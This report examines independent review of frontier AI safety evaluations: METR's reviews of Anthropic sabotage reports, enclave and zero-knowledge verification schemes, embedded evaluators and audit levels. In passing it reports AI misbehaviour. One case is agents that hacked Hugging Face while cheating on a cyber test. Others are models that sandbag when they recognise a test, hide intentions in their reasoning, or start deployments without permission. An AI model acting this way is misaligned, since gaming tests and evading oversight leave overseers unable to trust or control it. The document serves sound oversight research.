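Some of the hidden text did matter, because part of the case that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model depended on estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into training it. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the figures but recommended summarizing their purpose, which Anthropic did. METR could say what role the estimates played in the argument, but it couldn't verify them.

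METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that would make the tests misleading if they were false. Anthropic had to confirm or deny, for example, that:

- it had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability;
- it had not trained the model's written reasoning to look harmless;
- METR had enough access to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen.

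METR asked for Anthropic's employees to be allowed to read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, who gave no sign of a substantial inconsistency. One interview is too few to rule out a mistake that another team would have noticed.

The most valuable correction came from a follow-up question. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This mattered because a model under such pressure could learn to hide bad intentions from the people who read its reasoning. METR could not have found the problem in the report, and might not have found it by running the model.

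The review took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. METR raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier version of its review, and three significant and nine minor ones in the final version. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that misaligned reasoning would be visible. It also thought the model's awareness of being tested might have distorted some results, but it agreed that the risk was very low.

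This was closer to journal peer review than the gpt-oss exercise in one respect: METR graded each objection by its importance and went through several rounds of revision with the authors. It also had much more access than most journal referees get. But no editor mediated between the two sides, and Anthropic could check the review for confidential information before publication, though it made no changes. Both models were already in use, so the review could not inform their original release.

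### The reviews of 2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in a similar way. METR saw five redacted passages and asked more than two dozen questions. It thought that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without improving the public's understanding much, but that Anthropic could have released part of one. It also objected to labeling another passage only "public safety" and would have added "operational security".

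METR found an important weakness by comparing the report with the model's system card. According to the report, none of 16 Anthropic employees believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The system card said that three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR couldn't tell from the description whether they had misunderstood the question or felt pressure to change their answers.

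Anthropic's private answers also helped METR. Anthropic said that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, but METR (2026) said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It published reviews of both the original and the revised report, so readers can see which objections Anthropic answered. METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review. During this pilot, Anthropic could veto publication of the entire review.

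In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The argument relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A journal might have asked for major revisions to a paper like this even if the referees believed its conclusion.

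A review can be sound and still not cover the model that people are most worried about. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover the changes it expected. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) makes clear that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

In its early 2026 assessment of four companies, METR tested their most capable internal models, with access to the models' raw reasoning, and wrote its own account of the risk. The companies could redact their confidential information, but their agreements gave them no right to approve the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small deployments without human permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. This kind of assessment is closer to a separate study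 than to peer review. Participation was voluntary, and a company could withdraw without METR announcing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company did.

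## Can a result be verified without revealing the model or the questions?

An evaluator who sends secret questions to a developer's servers has to trust the developer not to keep them. The developer could give the evaluator the weights instead, but then it has to trust the evaluator to keep them secure. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights so that it could keep its questions secret. Readers of the published score have to trust both sides, because they can't check which model answered or which questions it got.

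Today the model's developer and the evaluator mostly rely on contracts and promises not to record anything. Cryptographic commitments, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could remove some of the need to trust each other.

### Commitments: fixing a file without showing it

A cryptographic commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to work back from the string to the file. To commit to its questions, an evaluator calculates

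c = H(r, m)

where m is the file of questions, r is a long random number and H is the hash function. It then publishes c with a date. Later it can show m and r to a reviewer, who repeats the calculation. If the result is c, the questions haven't changed.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the evaluator committed to a danger threshold of 45%, anybody could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched the commitment.

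The evaluator can also hash each question separately, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one string is left. With 200 questions, the evaluator could later publish any one of them, plus eight hashes, to prove that it was on the original list while keeping the other 199 secret.

Commitments take very little computation even for a huge model, because a computer only has to read the file. But they don't show that anyone ran the test, or stop a developer from committing to five versions of a model and later naming the one whose score it likes best. To prevent this, each side should publish a single commitment in a public log that it can't edit.

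### Enclaves: running both secrets on protected hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. As Trask and colleagues describe it, an enclave works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
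2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list of hashes.
4. Each party compares the list with the software it agreed to. If they match, it sends in its secret file over an encrypted connection.
5. The enclave runs the program, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the key.

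(Engineers call the signed list an attestation. It comes from a chip and describes software, so it can't replace an attestation by an independent reviewer.)

An enclave protects a customer from the owner of the computer. When the model and the questions are both secret, the developer and the evaluator also need protection from each other. The developer's program for running the model could copy the questions to a hidden file, and the evaluator's scoring program could output the model's weights disguised as scores. Each side therefore needs to inspect the other's code, which may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

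### The 200 secret questions in an enclave

Suppose an outside evaluator holds the 200 secret questions from the invented test. The procedure below is close to the one Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Attestable Audits*.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. The evaluator publishes commitments to the questions, the answer key, the prompt and the scoring program.
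2. Either side rents an enclave, and both check its signed list of software.
3. Both upload their encrypted files. The enclave hashes them and stops if they don't match the commitments.
4. The model answers the questions, and the scoring program marks 140 of them right.
5. The enclave signs a record that contains the hashes and the score of 70%, and the evaluator publishes it.

Anyone can now check the record without seeing a weight or a question. If nobody has broken the enclave, the record settles only some of what a reader would want to know:

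| Question about the 70% | Answer from the signed record |
| --- | --- |
| Did the committed model produce it? | Yes |
| Did the model get the committed questions, unchanged? | Yes |
| Did the committed program mark 140 answers right? | Yes |
| Is the test valid, and is the answer key correct? | Unknown. The enclave would sign a score based on a faulty key just the same |
| Was the elicitation adequate? | Unknown. The record fixes the prompt, but a better prompt might have scored 85% |
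| Did the model do its best? | Unknown. It could still recognise the test and underperform |
| Was this the only run? | Unknown, unless a public log lists every run |
| Do customers get the same model? | Unknown without a further check |

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) likewise says that a result verified by its system is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

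Releasing only the score would also make grading errors harder to find. The two sides can agree to give the evaluator the model's answers as well. The developer then can't check the grading, so a third party allowed to see both the questions and the answers would be useful.

### What the enclave pilots tested

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the team put GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset into an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The transfer and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

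Schnabl and colleagues ran a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (individual weights), but in enclaves on ordinary processors. They had to compress it to 4 bits per weight to fit it into memory. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip without an enclave. They put the extra cost over a graphics chip at 21.7 times, but that figure leaves out the cost of the enclave itself. Their prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, imply a factor of nearly 50. Most of the cost came from the slow processors, and the researchers expect an enclave on a suitable graphics chip to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

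The first pilot with real secrets on both sides came in 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed, covering chemical, biological and nuclear hazards and cyberattacks, among other subjects. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts on content that is harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

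Trask and colleagues give no scores or running times for the pilot. They put the slowdown caused by the enclave at less than 5%, a figure that comes from NVIDIA.

They acknowledge the pilot's weaknesses. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's software because rewriting it to allow this would have taken too much engineering, but AVERI accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get the same hash, because the build process uses private signing keys. In theory, cheating would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude, but here Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. The pilot made an accidental leak of the prompts much less likely, but a determined developer in Google's position would have faced weaker barriers than the theory assumes.

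### Hardware makers and side channels

Everyone who uses an enclave has to trust the manufacturer to protect its signing keys. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so readers can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false score less likely but a leak more likely. If two makers' enclaves each have an independent 2% chance of being broken, the chance that neither signature can be trusted is 0.04%, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks the secrets is almost 4%.

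Secrets can also leak through side channels, such as how long a computation takes or how much power it uses. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that when a model is spread over many enclaves, the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

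Whoever hosts the enclave has physical access to its chip. A developer that hosts it could use that access to try to extract the evaluator's questions, and any other host could try to extract the developer's weights. If the questions are stolen, the evaluator loses a test, but stolen weights can't be recalled, so developers will probably insist on hosting.

### Zero-knowledge proofs: checking the calculation itself

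A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it, and it doesn't require trust in a chip. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model, and commits to every intermediate number. It then shows that these numbers satisfy the equations that make up the model. The checker tests all the equations together at random points, because checking each one would be as much work as running the model.

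This works because the developer combines the equations into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the checker picks a point at random from N possibilities, a false claim passes with probability

P ≤ d/N

With d = 1,000,000 and N = 2¹²⁴, that is less than 1 in 10³¹. *Sable*, a recent proof system (Solberg, 2026), draws most of its random points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. To make a proof zero-knowledge, the developer also mixes in random numbers so that no one can learn anything about the weights from the values the proof reveals.

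South and colleagues did some of the early work on applying such proofs to evaluations. Also in 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented ZkAudit in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. ZkAudit also proves that hidden weights came from training on a hidden dataset to which the developer has committed. An auditor could in principle use it to check whether published test questions were in that dataset. However, it reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against data tampering.

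Researchers can now handle much larger models than they could then. *ZKTorch* (2025) covered a standard suite of small models of many kinds and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, on the same Llama model. According to Solberg, zkLLM can handle models of up to 13 billion parameters. He also describes FlashProve, a competing system from Anthropic.

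| System | Language model timed | Parameters | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes per run of the model | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | about 111 tokens per second | Yes |

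Proving 200 one-letter answers from the tiny nanoGPT would have taken South and colleagues' system more than six days. FlashProve would need about half an hour for a model over a million times as large, if each question fits into 1,024 tokens. These times are only roughly comparable because the hardware and the exact claims being proved differ. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one, so proving an answer that follows long reasoning would take much more work.

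Sable proves whole replies and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, but it takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. It is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. At one proof per answer, 100 runs of the 200-question test would produce that many. He therefore intends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a much faster method that opens only part of the calculation for checking. Committing to the calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the proof includes some of the model's weights, so the method would suit a trusted auditor better than the public.

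These systems can hide the model from the evaluator, but they don't hide the questions from the developer, which has to run the model on them to produce the proof. An evaluator could commit to the 200 questions, reveal them after the developer has committed to the weights, and receive a proven score, but the questions would then no longer be secret. That is acceptable if the evaluator plans to publish the test anyway, but an enclave is better for questions it wants to reuse.

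The model covered by the proof may also differ slightly from the original. AI chips round decimal numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On one text collection, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A difference that small could still matter if the original model scores just above a danger threshold.

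### Is it the same model that people use?

A developer could get a good score for one model and then serve customers a different one. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by also running the public service in an enclave, which will not start unless the hash of the weights matches the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed record that links it to the audit.

South and colleagues propose random challenges instead. The developer answers customers immediately, and has to prove a reply only if somebody asks. Suppose that it secretly uses a different model for 5% of requests. If auditors challenge 60 replies at random, the chance that they catch at least one substitution is

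1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This takes far less computation than proving every reply, but the developer must serve a version of the model whose replies it can prove, and save enough information to produce the proofs later. The hash covers only the weights, so the filters and instructions could still differ from those used in the test.

*AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible with current methods. But any certificate goes out of date when the model is updated. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, recommends technical verification even between rivals such as China and the United States, and argues that it must be continuous because developers update models rapidly.

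### Tests in which the model uses tools

The published pilots and proofs mostly cover question-and-answer tests, while many cyber evaluations give the model tools and hours to work. An enclave protects secrets by restricting what can leave it, but an agent that searches the web would send out text based on the secret task, and perhaps the task itself.

Testers can avoid this by putting the tools and simulated target computers inside the enclave. Both sides then have to inspect much more software, and any weakness in it could let the secrets leak. An agent skilled at cyberattacks might look for one. Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave would halt if a model altered its own weights or surroundings, because the hashes would no longer match. But the checks they describe run as the software loads, so something would have to repeat them during the test.

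A zero-knowledge proof can show that the model produced a particular command after reading a particular web page, but not that the page really came from the web. Proving long tasks also takes a lot of computation. Solberg reports results for up to 16,384 tokens, and an agent that works for hours can easily produce more.

### What is practical for a frontier model now

A developer can publish a commitment to any model today. Enclaves are practical for question-and-answer tests of models that fit on one chip. The H100 in Google's pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as future work, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for the largest frontier models.

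Zero-knowledge proofs now work on larger models than the enclave pilots used. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends them for on-demand audits where a delay is acceptable and the parties don't want to rely on hardware. They require a lot of storage, but not a prohibitive amount. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, needs about 32 bytes per parameter for its encoded copy of the weights, or 32 terabytes for a trillion parameters. However, FlashProve's result is for a compressed public model, and a developer would have to show that a proof-friendly version of its own flagship model behaves like the original.

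Coordination is another obstacle. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, whereas anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof later. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck than computing. Standard contracts and pre-approved software would shorten both steps. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

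For a flagship model, the evaluator will usually still have to send its questions to the developer's servers under a no-logging agreement. Both sides can at least publish commitments first. A trusted reviewer on the developer's premises could then load the committed weights, rerun a random sample of the questions and compare the answers with the saved ones. Some answers will differ because of rounding, so both sides should agree in advance how many mismatches to tolerate.

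## Who can review independently, and quickly enough to matter?

A reviewer who reruns secret questions on a developer's premises needs the right expertise, independence from the developer, and enough time before the release. Every kind of reviewer now available falls short on at least one of these.

### Journals, institutes, non-profits and auditors

Academic journals and conferences provide the most familiar kind of independent review. An editor or committee chooses the referees, and the authors don't pay them. But referees usually see only the paper and any accompanying code or data, and a large conference such as NeurIPS takes about four months to decide.

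Government institutes often get better access to models, and they don't need the companies' money. They don't certify models as safe, though, because AISI considers the science "too nascent". Non-profits such as METR and SecureBio also do a lot of outside testing, and commercial firms are beginning to join them. The distinction between non-profit and commercial testers isn't always clear. For example, Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can make a profit but also has a stated public purpose.

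An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. The evaluator can come from either a non-profit or a commercial firm.

| Reviewer | Access | Who pays | Who controls publication | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journals and conferences | The paper and any attached code or data | Referees usually work unpaid | The editor accepts or rejects; the authors choose what to submit | About four months or more |
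| Government institutes | Often a helpful-only model | Taxpayers | The institute, which leaves out company secrets | A week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Non-profit evaluators | From an API to internal documents and staff | Mostly donors, sometimes the developer | The evaluator, but the developer can usually redact and has sometimes had a veto | From 4 business days to about ten weeks |
| Commercial auditors | Depends on the contract | Usually the audited company | Depends on the contract | Probably weeks to months |
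| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's, in principle | The developer or the evaluator's donors | In dispute in autumn 2026 | Probably months |

Hiring outside testers doesn't make a review independent if the company still draws the conclusions. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google DeepMind's own experts used the outside testers' analyses and raw data to rate how severe the harms were and write the reports. The company also paid the testers for their time.

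Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the work under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with the companies, and that giving all the auditing to one institution would concentrate power. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, much as they do in financial auditing. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that could be hired to do these audits, including METR and Apollo Research. Their point about hiring is still plausible, but it applies to private evaluators too.

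### Fitting a review between two releases

In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR dates its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later. Ten weeks is long enough for a careful review, but evaluators seldom get the new model early in that period.

SecureBio got only four business days to test Astra's biological abilities before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI and SecureBio had agreed on five, and SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work to fit. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice of a test.

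A review of twenty business days, or four weeks, would fit between the two OpenAI releases if the developer handed over a near-final model in time. METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report took about ten weeks, and one that long would finish just as the next model came out.

But evaluation methods last longer than models. TroubleshootingBench, for example, was about 13 months old when OpenAI released Astra. A journal could have reviewed the test's design in that time, even with two rounds of revision. Before each release, a faster reviewer would then only need to check how OpenAI had run the test and whether anything important had changed.

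Reviewers can also start earlier. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and rewards used in its training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo designed these assessments to look for scheming, but early access would help with biology and cyber tests too. The evaluator could prepare its tools on an intermediate version and spend the last few weeks testing the final one.

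### The pledges of September 2026

Interest in embedding evaluators grew after serious incidents that summer, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

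On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want all frontier companies to embed evaluators, on at least these conditions:

- No AI developer owns or governs the evaluator, has other significant business with it, or makes payment depend on its findings.
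- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. The company can redact only for a limited time and to protect specific interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
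- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was not independent. It chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A firm that helps sell a developer's products has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer, even if the firm's evaluators are scrupulous.

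The signatories offer AEF-1, the Forum's own standard, as an example of how to codify such terms. Evaluators that adopt it publish their answers to questions about the conditions of the evaluation and their conflicts of interest. METR used it for its early 2026 assessment of four companies, and SecureBio applies an extended version to all its assessments. Unlike STREAM, which developers use to describe a test, AEF-1 is for evaluators to describe their dealings with the developer. Using AEF-1 didn't get SecureBio more time with Astra, but it gave the public a reason to treat the result with more caution.

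OpenAI published its own principles in September. According to Reuters' summary, the developer and assessor should agree on scope and access before testing, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. The assessor controls its findings, while the developer can protect sensitive information. These principles cover the relationship between the two sides, whereas OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, deals more with how to design a valid test.

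It is hard to decide what counts as sensitive. Information about training methods, for instance, can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

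Anthropic's rule for new evaluators is the more worrying of the two. Readers have the most reason to want proof that a new evaluator could publish a critical report, because it has no public record of independence.

### Access is not yet evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an important objection. An evaluator could spend months at a developer's office and report that nothing looked alarming, but readers would learn little unless they knew what the evaluator had looked for and whether the evaluator could have found it.

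METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but according to Reuters they needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they would have missed some of the most important evidence.

On 30 September, Apollo Research published principles for embedded evaluations that centre on checking claims and reporting the results publicly. The next day it applied the idea to scheming, setting out four claims that it thinks every safety case about scheming must make and the access an evaluator would need to verify them.

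The same approach works for dangerous capabilities. In the invented 400-question test, the developer might claim that 70% was the highest score any version of its model had reached. An embedded evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Agree on what "any version" means, so that the developer can't later exclude an awkward one.
2. Decide what would refute the claim, in this case a record of a higher score.
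3. Get the full log of test runs, and compare it with computing records to look for missing ones.
4. Report that the claim is true, false or unverified, and list any records the developer withheld.

If the log shows that another version scored 78%, the claim is false. An outsider with only an API to the final model could not have discovered this. Checking claims also requires the developer to first make a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. But a developer may offer only claims it expects to pass, so evaluators also need to be free to propose their own.

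### What was in place by December 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives their assignments:

- Apollo Research will check whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.
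- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Depending on the task, embedded evaluators can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is much more than most outside evaluators have had. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo's terms, which include a team of six, a four-month period and two reports.

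Critics say the programme still falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assignments are narrow, that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

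The rule about employees matters more because OpenAI had dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may be reluctant to tell an assessor about a mistake, particularly if OpenAI has to know about the conversation.

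None of the four assignments is a review of OpenAI's biological or cyber capability tests, so the pilot could reveal a lot about alignment and monitoring while leaving the ProtocolQA threshold, for example, as hard to judge as before. At the end of November, the agreements were only two weeks old and the reports were still to come. Anthropic had named Faculty in September without settling what its evaluators could see or how they would report. It was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds.

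### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. These describe how much confidence a reader can have in the auditor's conclusion, unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
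| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view inside models, safety documents, decision records, interviews | That the areas sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
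| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Very little, though a completely new way to cheat could succeed | Several million dollars a year |

For the 400-question test, an AAL-1 auditor could put its own questions to the model and look for obvious gaps in the documents. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the tests and could discover that the developer had reported only its most favourable results. Finding a model the developer had trained in secret would probably take an AAL-3 audit.

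Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI's pilot has some of the access and duration of an AAL-2 audit, but its assignments look too narrow, because an AAL-2 audit would also examine the company's practices more broadly.

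An audit that takes months can't be repeated for every release. The proposed solution is to check each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a shorter review, and software would continuously monitor the deployed system for changes. This seems sensible, provided that the shorter review includes dangerous-capability tests, since an annual audit of procedures doesn't measure what a new model can do.

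### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that outside findings had changed anything. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

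Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For each of those, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as having no documented response. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the real response rate would be 102 out of 179, or 57%. The count could also overstate responses, because a company might credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned. Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" also takes judgement, and Casper, who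 signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter and co-wrote two proposals for deeper outside access, isn't a neutral observer.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release. The gpt-oss and sabotage-report reviews also led OpenAI and Anthropic to make changes. These companies had invited the reviewers, who could follow up in person, so findings from uninvited reviewers would probably have less effect. These cases also can't be compared directly with the Belfer Center's figure, because adopting a recommendation about a test is often easier than changing a model.

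The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders usually can't see whether a company acted on a finding, but much weaker evidence that the company didn't act. Outsiders could tell more easily if companies replied publicly to each significant finding, even if only to disagree.

### Money, access and a small field

An auditor has a reason to be lenient when the client can hire someone else. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

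One way to arrange this is a pooled fund that all developers pay into. An independent board would choose and pay the evaluators, so no company could dismiss one over a harsh report. At $1 million each, four AAL-2 audits a year at each of five companies would cost about $20 million. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. Auditing all five companies would cost no more than about a tenth of what either expects to spend annually, so expense is not a convincing reason to let companies choose and pay their own auditors.

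A pooled fund wouldn't remove reviewers' dependence on companies for access. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR and Redwood Research also admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their Hugging Face report. They stood by its findings, but the admission shows that this pressure can affect a report even when companies don't pay the reviewers.

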